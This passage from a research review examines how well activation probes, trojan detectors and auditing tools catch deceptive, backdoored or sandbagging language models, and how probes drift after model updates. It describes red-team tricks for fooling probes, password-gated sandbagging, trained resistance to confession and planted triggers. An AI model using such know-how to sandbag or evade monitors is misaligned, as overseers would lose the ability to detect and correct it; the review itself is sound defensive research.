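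Even with this advantage, the judge scored lower than it did on prompted lies from the two base models (0.97 and 0.95). It scored only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning in this way. The 0.82 is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge would do against a model that kept its beliefs out of its reasoning.

The test may also have been easy for all the detectors, because the model organisms learned from transcripts of a model following instructions and were not trained to evade detection.

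### What each design can isolate

Few of these studies can separate more than one source of variation.

| Study | Differences between models | Differences between kinds of lie | Prompted or trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues; Natarajan and colleagues | No | Yes, almost entirely within one model | No |
| Boxo and colleagues | Partly, since each model wrote its own test material | No | No |
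| Liars' Bench; Al Zami and colleagues | Yes, on the datasets that models share | Yes | No, since the trained lies are about other subjects |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Yes, with the same questions for three models | No, mainly role-play | No |
| Zolfaghari | Partly, since training settings differed | No | No |
| Cooney and colleagues, prompted lies | Yes, across 31 models | No, since the scores combine many motives | No |
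| Cooney and colleagues, trained lies | No, with two closely related base models | Partly, across seven designs | Only for the gender lies, on one base model |
| Hopkins and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

The last column matters most for a hidden goal, which a model would probably acquire in training rather than from a prompt. Only one comparison in that column keeps the kind of lie fixed, and it uses a single base model. The 13 organisms don't supply the missing range of base models, because six come from one Qwen model and seven from its close relative. To find out whether fine-tuning generally weakens a detector, researchers would have to get several unrelated base models to tell the same lies, both through prompting and through training.

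## Does a probe tested on one version of a model work on the next?

In the deception studies that covered several models, researchers trained a new probe for each model. A company that often updates its model would rather keep the probe it has already tested. Whether that probe still works depends on how the update changes the activations it reads.

### Lost signals, rotated directions and shifted scores

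An update can remove the signal. If the new activations no longer differ between harmful and harmless prompts, retraining the probe won't help.

The signal can also remain but point in a different direction. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, calculates the effect in an idealised case where harmful and harmless prompts form two equal, round clouds of activations. If the line between their centres turns by an angle θ, a frozen probe keeps cos θ of the separation between the two classes. A turn of 30 degrees leaves 87% of the separation, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87, while a turn of 90 degrees would reduce the probe to chance.

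Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model trained on text written by a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On the distilled models, the probes kept more separation than expected from the angle. One likely reason is that a probe's score depends only on movement along its weight vector w, so rotation at right angles to w has no effect.

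Finally, all the scores can rise or fall together, as they do when fine-tuning adds a fixed vector to the activations. In a made-up example, a probe flags every prompt that scores 4 or more.

| Score before the update | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 8 | 25 |
| 3 | 90 | 15 |
| 2 | 200 | 10 |
| 1 | 700 | 0 |

The probe flags 10 of the 1,000 harmless prompts (1%) and 75 of the 100 harmful ones. If an update adds 1 to every score, the prompts that used to score 3 reach the threshold, and the probe flags 100 harmless prompts (10%) and 90 harmful ones. If the update subtracts 1 instead, the probe flags 2 harmless prompts and 50 harmful ones. AUROC is 0.97 in all three cases. Users would probably complain about the extra false alarms, but the missed harmful prompts could go unnoticed.

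### 2,520 cells from two models

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Evan Duan measured how well frozen probes rank prompts after routine model updates. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, and telling unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

Duan then updated the models in twelve ways: five kinds of quantisation, three LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged into the model's weights, and QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantised model. Duan planned 2,880 cells, one for each combination of model, task, update, layer and repeat of the probe's training, and completed 2,520 because some quantised versions of Gemma weren't available.

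| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the kind | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between QLoRA and LoRA may come partly from the training data. The QLoRA adapters were trained only on safety data, while the LoRA figures also include adapters for general instructions and for removing personal information.

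Privacy probes were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe requests with safe lookalikes. Some of the updates had directly retrained how the models handle personal information, which may partly explain this. But safety training did little damage to the probes for unsafe requests, so training on a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for it.

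In most cases the signal was still there. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cells where Duan tried this. Retraining the probe can recover less after other kinds of training. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Probes retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, recovering about half of the loss.

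Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels, called realignment:

1. Run the same prompts through the old and new models and record both sets of activations at the probe's layer.
2. Fit a matrix A that maps each new activation as closely as possible onto the old one.
3. Multiply every later activation by A before applying the frozen probe.

Of the 216 cells in this test, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. When Duan deliberately mismatched the old and new activations before fitting the matrix, the method failed, as it should. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the probe's AUROC above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.90 to 0.65 and then rose to 0.71 would have passed. The repairs were often much better. Privacy probes, for example, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

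The 2,520 cells come from only 21 updated models, each contributing 120. Merging an adapter barely changes the result, and the cells with large drops under LoRA and merged LoRA overlapped by 98%. Without the merged copies, the evidence on fine-tuning comes from eight trained adapters, four for each original model. Duan calculated the 95% interval for the LoRA figure, 39.8% to 47.0%, as if all 720 cells were independent, so it is too narrow for a claim about other models or adapters.

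Duan also trained predictors to identify which probes an update would damage. The predictors beat simple averages by the planned margin on new updates, new kinds of update and new monitoring tasks, but not on a new model. Duan acknowledges that two models are too few to show that the results generalise to others.

Testing two models can refute the assumption that frozen probes always work after fine-tuning, since one clear failure would be enough. It can't show that probes generally work after quantisation, because that claim also covers models nobody has tested.

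### Frozen thresholds

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then applied the probes to the next version of each model without changing the probes or the thresholds. They tested 16 public updates and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for 18 combinations of update and dataset.

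The false positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the developer turned the base version of Mistral 7B into a chat model, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. The table shows this update and four others. Its ratios are averages over many random splits of the data, so the first ratio is slightly higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01.

| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
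|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first fine-tuned version to the next stage | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

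Across the 18 cells, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. Duan's AUROC criteria would not have flagged any of these changes. The drop of more than half, in the update from Mistral chat 0.1 to 0.2, is the more dangerous kind of failure because the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before.

The results don't show which kinds of update are riskiest. Eight of the nine cells in the first phase had large changes, compared with three of nine in the second. But the first phase mostly covered steps from base to chat models and used raw text, while the second mostly covered updates to chat models and used their chat formats. Some updates also changed the default system prompt or other settings. Three cells in the second phase changed category when the researchers read activations only at the end of the prompt instead of averaging over the user's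 message.

Shifts in the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores explain most of the changes in the false positive rate. Because the threshold lies far out in the tail, a 30% increase in spread around the same average raises the rate from 1% to 3.7% if the scores follow a bell curve. In the second phase, Shire and Kim used the new average and spread to recalculate the false positive rate in 63 cells, covering several layers for each update. The recalculated rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate in 90.5% of the cells, but in only 77% of the 22 cells where the rate had changed substantially. *Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, offers a possible explanation for such shifts: chat training keeps the base model's features relevant but changes how their values are distributed.

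Even a short fine-tune can change the threshold a probe needs. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B on either safety data or general instructions. After only 25 steps on one safety dataset, the false positive rate was typically off target by a factor of about 10, compared with 1.6 for general instructions. The error was smaller after longer training, but they trained only one adapter for each dataset and length.

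Shire and Kim's LoRA adapters hurt the ranking much less than Duan's did, with a median AUROC loss of about 0.009. The two studies used different models, data and amounts of training, and Shire and Kim could not explain why the losses differed. They also used the layer where the probe had worked best, while Duan's figure covers six fixed layers.

### Resetting the threshold

The obvious fix is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in the nine cells of the first phase, and the average false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

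An individual reset is less exact than those averages suggest. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and chance alone can leave the true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reset thresholds with only 100 harmless prompts and a 5% target, and the rates on new prompts ranged from 4% to 9%.

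Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore the catch rate. After Mistral's update from base to chat, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 39.6% to 35.1% in one dataset and from 71.3% to 62.6% in the other, even with the threshold reset. The nine cells also did not include the later Mistral update that halved detection.

The stored prompts have to resemble the harmless prompts that the probe will be used on, and none of them can be harmful. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

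An operator would still have to check the threshold after realignment. In Shire and Kim's tests, realignment preserved AUROC, but the false positive rate was often still off target by a factor of more than 1.5. With one way of fitting the matrix, this happened in every case. Duan's 111 successful repairs therefore show only that realignment can restore a probe's ranking.

### From base model to assistant

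Developers turn a base model into an assistant in stages. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then train on comparisons between answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning. The first stage seems to affect probes the most.

Shire and Kim describe two anonymous papers from October 2026 that follow frozen probes through these stages. *The Base Case* used OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B, with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate. The probes' ranking stayed intact, but the false positive rate drifted, though less when the starting checkpoint had already been through post-training. *Fighting the Drift* compared frozen probes with new ones on OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B, and found that most of the gap between them opened after supervised fine-tuning. Realignment closed much of this gap but sometimes left the probe worse than before.

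The direction of the signal follows the same pattern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions at different training stages of two OLMo models. The directions at the three later stages were within about 4 degrees of one another, but the base model's was about 44 degrees away from them in the 7-billion-parameter model and 34 degrees in the larger one.

However, a small angle is not enough to approve a probe, because Tsatsos found no clear relationship between the angle and the change in AUROC. Thresholds are a separate problem, because at their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones.

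### Deciding whether to reuse a probe

For a frozen probe, two checkpoints can count as the same individual if its true and false positive rates at the current threshold differ between them by no more than a margin the operator chose in advance. This resembles Ferrario's test of identity over time. The operator has to measure both rates, because they can differ even between checkpoints with similar names or activations. The false positive rate tripled from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, even though a standard measure of similarity between activations, on which 1 is a perfect match, was at least 0.993 at every layer.

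Some probes may still work on the next version of a model while others fail. After the same fine-tuning, a company might be able to keep its probe for unsafe requests but have to replace its privacy probe. Even if a probe still works, a conclusion about the old version may not hold for the new one. For example, further training could give a model a hidden goal without changing how well the probe detects harmful requests.

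Shire and Kim recommend measuring the false positive rate again after every update. Together, the studies suggest these tests:

| Change | Tests before the probe goes back into use |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | False positive rate on stored harmless prompts, and a small check on labelled harmful ones |
| Fine-tuning, or a new version from the same base model | False positive rate, true positive rate and AUROC, with enough labelled prompts to detect a meaningful loss |
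| First step from base model to assistant | The same tests, with a newly trained probe for comparison |
| Model trained from scratch | A new probe, a new threshold and a full set of tests |
| New chat format or system prompt | Both error rates on prompts in the new format |

The probe's threshold needs to be checked on a quantised model because Duan's reassuring results concern ranking. If only the false positive rate has changed, the operator can reset the threshold and then measure the catch rate again. If AUROC has fallen, the operator should realign or retrain the probe before setting a new threshold. If a newly trained probe also fails, the layer it reads may no longer contain a usable signal.

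### Many checkpoints from one training run

A probe that still works after an update has passed a test on a model closely related to the one it was trained on. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same number of layers and activations of the same length, and the probes did no better than chance. Tsatsos's probes worked on all eight successors because those models had kept much of the base models' internal structure, so the eight results are not independent tests of a probing method.

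Researchers who test several checkpoints from one training run are measuring one model repeatedly as it develops. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) follows OLMo 3 7B through its initial training. The error rate of a probe for true statements fell from 28.6% after 10,000 steps to 15.1% at the end of the first stage and 10.5% at the end of the second. These results describe how the signal develops in OLMo 3, and it may develop differently in other models.

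Models post-trained from the same base model are also related. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied six base models and followed three of them through post-training. One of those three, OLMo 3 7B, has three lines of post-training, each with its own checkpoints. Counting every checkpoint as a model would give too much weight to whatever is peculiar to OLMo 3. By the design-effect formula, if results from the same base model have a correlation of 0.9, 20 checkpoints spread evenly over four base models are equivalent to only about 4.3 independent ones.

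Checkpoints are the right cases for testing a claim about updates, such as how often a developer's usual fine-tuning moves a threshold. Each update counts as one trial, but the trials can be related. Shire and Kim's 16 updates come from six model families, and six of the updates involve Llama 3 or models built from it. Shire and Kim also count the change from OLMo 2's base model to its final assistant twice, once as a single update and once as three smaller ones.

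## What happens when whole models are the cases to be classified?

Even if a probe's error rates stay the same after an update, it still scores only responses. To judge a whole model, an auditor has to combine those scores into one verdict.

### From response scores to a verdict on a model

An auditor can summarise a model's scores by their mean, their maximum or the share of responses above the probe's threshold. The auditor then compares that statistic with the same statistic for reference models, whose true state is known.

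The mean suits a trait that affects most responses but can miss a rare one. Suppose honest responses score 5, lies score 8, and a model lies once in 100 responses. Its mean is 5.03, and ordinary differences between models would hide the extra 0.03. The maximum would pick up that single lie, but it also tends to rise with the number of responses, because any honest response could score unusually high by chance. The share of responses flagged is less sensitive to one odd response, but it can also miss a model that rarely lies.

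Whichever summary the auditor chooses, the share of honest models wrongly accused can differ greatly from the probe's false positive rate on individual responses. For example, an auditor might collect 1,000 responses from each of 100 honest models. If the probe flags 1% of them, the flags may be spread evenly across the models or concentrated in a few.

| Rule for accusing a model | Every model has a false positive rate of 1% | 90 models have a rate of 0.5% and ten have 5.5% |
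|---|---|---|
| At least one flagged response | Nearly all 100 accused | About 99 accused |
| More than 2% of responses flagged | Usually none accused | Ten accused |

Under the second rule, the auditor wrongly accuses either almost no models or a tenth of them, even though the probe's overall false positive rate is the same in both cases. The ten accused models might share a harmless habit of speech that the probe flags as lying. Collecting 100,000 responses from each model would not clear them, since their false positive rate would still be about 5.5%. To discover such models, the auditor has to test the probe on many honest models and use the results to set the threshold for accusing a model.

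### 19,264 models in TrojAI

The largest test of this kind by far comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. It concerned trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and that a particular trigger sets off. For example, an image classifier might recognise traffic signs correctly unless a red polygon appears on one.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers in the TrojAI programme built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models performed tasks such as classifying images, recognising malware and answering questions. Research teams wrote detectors that took in a whole model and returned the probability that it had a trojan. AUROC in TrojAI therefore compares models rather than responses, and each model counts once, however many inputs the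 detector tries on it.

In each round of the programme, teams received a set of labelled models for training, then sent their detectors to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST ran the detectors on hidden models without network access, so that teams could not inspect the test models by hand. Because teams could submit repeatedly and gradually learn about the test set, most rounds also had a holdout set, on which the testers ran only the best detectors. The image round of February 2021 had 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models.

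The testers found some overfitting to the training models. In the February 2021 round, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but well enough on the hidden ones to reach the round's target. Teams did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they had apparently not used their repeated submissions to overfit to the test set.

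Detectors had more trouble with models from other rounds. The testers took detectors from three rounds of image classification and ran each on models from the other rounds. One team's detectors did well in the December 2020 round, which they were designed for, but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. Another team's later detectors did better on other rounds' models, though still unevenly. NIST warns on the programme's website that a leaderboard score applies only to that dataset and does not indicate a detector's general quality. A test on 288 new models is therefore still narrow if the same people made them all by the same process.

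The detectors' accuracy often changed little with a model's architecture or source data, but was sensitive to the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the training data. In early rounds, the testers trained image models from scratch, so the weights differed greatly between models. Later they planted trojans in existing models, which changed the weights only slightly. Reese and colleagues say this made detection easier in some ways, especially for methods that examine weights.

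Clean models also caused persistent false alarms. A classifier can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may mistake the resulting weakness for a trojan. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural vulnerabilities.

In an August 2024 round on Windows malware, the five detectors that the testers selected for analysis had an average AUROC of about 0.72. At a fixed threshold, the detectors correctly identified about 83% of trojaned models but only about 28% of clean ones, going by the testers' breakdown. Rejecting every flagged model would therefore have meant rejecting most of the clean ones.

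### Language models and linear probes in TrojAI

Only 194 of the TrojAI models, about 1%, were large language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. The first language-model round, in April 2024, had 12 training models and 12 test models. The testers had hoped to learn which of 16 features of a model's construction affected detection, but they judged 12 models too few for that analysis. Even with only two settings per feature, 16 features allow 65,536 combinations, so any two of the 12 models probably differed in several ways.

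A round in October 2024 had 136 test models but only 11 for training. The detectors' AUROC was below 0.6. Their cross-entropy, a penalty for confident mistakes, was above 1.0, whereas a detector that gave every model a 50% chance of having a trojan would have scored 0.69. The testers skipped this round too in their analysis of what helps detectors, because the detectors barely worked.

Four teams had a perfect AUROC in the April round. The testers later tried those teams' detectors on 12 models that had failed the round's entry requirements because their trojans worked less than 95% of the time. AUROC varied widely and fell to roughly chance in the worst case. The same kind of change had made little difference in an earlier round on smaller question-answering models, where the median drop was less than 0.05. If half of the 12 original test models had trojans, a perfect AUROC meant correctly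 ranking only 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, and those trojans all worked at least 95% of the time.

Reese and colleagues also report an experiment with linear probes on 40 models built for the April round. The researchers knew the trigger for every trojan, so they could give each model prompts with and without the trigger. For each trojan, they trained a probe at every layer to detect when the trojan was active. Some of the prompts without the trigger contained its last word, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising that word.

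The AUROC at the best layer averaged 0.935 over all the trojans. It was 0.998 when the researchers had trained the model to give the trojan's response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. No other training setting was nearly as strongly correlated with the probes' performance. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best layer using the test data.

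The probes identified inputs that set off a known trojan, so their success supports claims about individual responses. An auditor with an unfamiliar model doesn't know the trigger, or whether there is one, so they can't assemble the prompts needed to train such a probe. The October detectors had to judge whole models without that information, so their failure is consistent with the probes' high AUROC.

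### Ten models in the sandbagging games

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide a capability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. In each of two games, a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. The sandbaggers performed better when their input contained a secret password, which showed that they had the hidden capability.

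Taylor and colleagues wanted to imitate an audit of a single untrusted model, so the blue team could compare each model with one trusted model, Llama 3.1 8B, but not with the other four. The blue team therefore had one example of a benign model but no estimate of how much benign models differ from one another.

The final game followed a practice game. In its first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

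| Model | True state | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. It would have got three right by calling them all benign. The team's estimates may be exaggerated, since winning required an estimate of at least 90% for every sandbagger and no more than 50% for every benign model.

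The blue team trained probes on each model by much the same method as the Apollo probe. To compare models, Taylor and colleagues averaged the scores over each response, then shifted them so that every model had the same median on ordinary chats. Cedar had raised scores across many of the tests, which was a correct warning sign, since it imitated a weaker model on many tasks. But the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on this, and called Cedar the only model that should be deployed.

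The red team had seen deception probes react to double negatives and repeated answer options, so it trained Baobab and Oak to produce both. As expected, the probes gave false alarms on both models. The blue team could see which phrases were responsible but found no clean way to remove their effect. A harmless habit can therefore raise one model's scores throughout a test, as in the invented example.

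Maple's probe scores were misleading for a different reason. They looked high compared with its scores on a small set of ordinary chats, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger, more varied set.

The trusted model did not do much to prevent false accusations either. Yew was a copy of the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The blue team expected a larger model to do better, so they found Yew's mistakes suspicious and gave it a 95% chance of sandbagging.

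Oak sandbagged only on hacking challenges, and only when its tool descriptions had the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces, it performed better. Its probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it wasn't. The blue team at least avoided relying on these scores, because they hadn't risen when the team asked Oak to underperform.

The improvement in phase two came from fine-tuning models on a single correct answer to a test question, which sharply raised Cedar's results on several tests. Later analysis showed that this would also have raised Oak's results on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team had run out of time to try it. Some benign models improved too, so a rise did not prove sandbagging.

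The blue team had done better in the practice game, classifying four of five models correctly. In that game, one sandbagger made obviously deliberate mistakes, and the benign models had no distracting habits. A combined success rate for the two games would depend mostly on how difficult the red team made each one. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates or give any statistical guarantee.

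The choice of base models is another limitation. In the final game, both sandbaggers came from Llama 3.3 70B and all three benign models came from other models, so a method that only recognised descendants of Llama 3.3 70B would have classified all five correctly. The rules forbade the blue team from working out where the models came from, but an automated detector might pick up the difference without anyone noticing.

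### Fifty-six models from one base model

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of models by varying the hidden behaviour and the training method separately. They made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

Each model first learned its behaviour from either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. The model was then trained not to confess when questioned, either with examples of discreet answers alone or with a stricter method that also penalised confessions. Training each of the 14 behaviours in all four combinations produced 56 models.

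An AI agent replaced the blue team. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, for 896 runs per tool. Repeating the runs averages out random variation in the agent's results, but the evidence still comes from 56 models, 14 behaviours and one base model.

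The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the milder method of discouraging confessions, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stricter method. On the second group, nine of the 12 tools made the agent less successful than using no tool, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

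Five of the tools read or altered the model's activations, though none was a linear probe. On the easiest configuration, these five raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training against confessions, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. A team that tested them only on the easiest configuration would have recommended them. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such benchmarks can create false confidence.

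Part of the gap may arise because the researchers refined the tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder training against confessions. The tools may therefore work better on models with that training, and the final results appear to include those 12.

AuditBench also can't show how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because every model in it has one and the agent always has to make ten guesses. TrojAI and the sandbagging games included clean models, and false positives were a major problem in both.

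### Hundreds of models as training examples

Researchers can also train a detector on models, using each one as a labelled example. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. One version mentioned tidal pools whatever the topic, and another added errors when asked to fix spelling.

The researchers then trained a single LoRA adapter across these versions. When they add this introspection adapter to a version and ask a general question about unusual behaviour, the model should describe what it has learned. Training had two stages:

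1. The adapter learned to produce the correct description for each version.
2. The researchers collected its answers on versions they had held back, graded them, and trained it to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.

For the main test on AuditBench, Shenoy and colleagues used an adapter trained on six of the collection's eight categories, which contain 598 of its 682 models. None of the training models resembled those in AuditBench, yet the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. This standard is generous, because an auditor who doesn't know the answer has to pick out the correct description from the wrong ones.

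The agent's success rate is closer to what an auditor needs. With the adapter, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of runs, versus 53% with the next-best tool in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool.

Held-out models from the training collection were a much easier test than AuditBench. Shenoy and colleagues varied the number of categories in the training set in experiments on a smaller base model, Qwen3 14B. With one category, 20.5% of descriptions of the held-out models were correct, and with seven, 64.4% were. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. Testing a detector on held-out models is therefore not enough to show that it will work on models someone else has made in another way.

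The mix of training models matters as well as their number. In another experiment on Llama, including a category of harmless role-play lowered the average rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples taught the adapter not to report harmful behaviour.

The adapter's main weakness is false positives. It tends to report behaviours from the training set in models that have none of them, especially in the original Llama model, the most obvious candidate for a clean reference.

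Shenoy and colleagues also tried an adapter on Cedar and Oak. With it, 33.0% of responses from these two models reported some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models, which don't sandbag. The difference is promising, but two sandbagging models are too few to set a threshold for accusing a model. The researchers used a different adapter for this test because they had found that training on other sandbagging models improved results on Cedar and Oak, so these two were no longer a fully independent test.

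Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, independently tested introspection adapters on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B. Seven had a hidden behaviour, such as switching to French after a rare trigger or adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes, and the eighth was a control. The rate of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the behaviour and how the model had been fine-tuned. Where the adapter failed, it described a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. An auditor therefore can't tell from a confident report whether the adapter works on the model being audited.

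Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each model from that model's own fine-tuning data. Their method gave some correct reports for each of the seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented reports. It needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. Only one of its eight trials was on a model with no behaviour to find.

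## How many models are enough?

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested introspection adapters on eight models, and Taylor and colleagues' blue team judged five in its final game. Even a perfect score on so few models would leave a lot of doubt about the result on the next model. Standard formulas quantify that doubt if the tested models are a fair sample of the models the claim is about.

### Bounds from a perfect score

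A detector's sensitivity is the share of misaligned models it flags, and its specificity is the share of benign models it clears. If the sensitivity is p and the test models are independent, the detector flags all n misaligned models with probability pⁿ. That probability is below 5% for any p under 0.05^(1/n), so if the detector flags all n, the 95% lower confidence bound on its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/n).

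| Misaligned models, all flagged | 95% lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 14 | 0.81 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

After five successes out of five, the detector might still miss 45% of such models. Gao calculated the same numbers, 59 and 299, for harmless cases because the formula is the same.

A detector that flags all 14 models has a lower bound of 0.81, and a single miss reduces it to 0.70. A lower bound of 0.95 takes 59 models with no misses, or 93 with one.

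Benign models should be counted separately, because success on misaligned models doesn't show how often benign ones are wrongly flagged. Even if Taylor and colleagues' blue team had correctly classified both sandbagging models and all three benign ones, the lower bounds would have been only 0.22 for sensitivity and 0.37 for specificity.

The formula also assumes that the team chose its detector before the test. A detector that catches half of all misaligned models has a 3% chance of catching five out of five. If a team tries 20 such detectors and their results are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

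### What 56 related models are worth

AuditBench has 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours, all with the same base model. If a detector flagged all 56, the strength of that evidence would depend on the claim it was meant to support.

| The detector also works on | Independent cases | Lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| New models with the same base, behaviours and training methods | Up to 56 | 0.95 |
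| New behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B | Nearer 14 | 0.81 |
| Other base models | 1 | 0.05 |

For a claim about new behaviours, the effective number of models depends on ρ, the correlation between results for the four models that share a behaviour. By the design-effect formula, 56 models in groups of four are equivalent to 56/(1 + 3ρ) independent ones. This gives 14 if the four always succeed or fail together, and about 22 if ρ is 0.5. For a claim about new training methods, there are only four combinations to count.

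Some differences between models matter much more than others. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 model organisms from two small base models, training each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

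They then tried to discover the quirks with four interpretability tools, none of them a linear probe. Success varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of the methods often changed with the quirk and the base model. Generating the training data differently also changed the results. Shuffling the data made little difference, although the researchers tested this on only one quirk.

Three model organisms that differ only in the order of their training data therefore provide little more evidence than one. A team that can build three should vary the base model or the training method instead.

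### Predicting accuracy on the next model

When the result for each model is a number, such as a probe's accuracy, a prediction interval gives the range in which the next model's result should fall. With k tested models, the 95% interval is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where s is the standard deviation between models and t comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the square root stands for the new model's own variation, and 1/k for the uncertainty in the mean. Testing more models shrinks only the second term, so the interval never becomes narrower than about 2s on each side.

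| Models tested | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6s |
| 4 | 3.6s |
| 13 | 2.3s |
| 32 | 2.1s |

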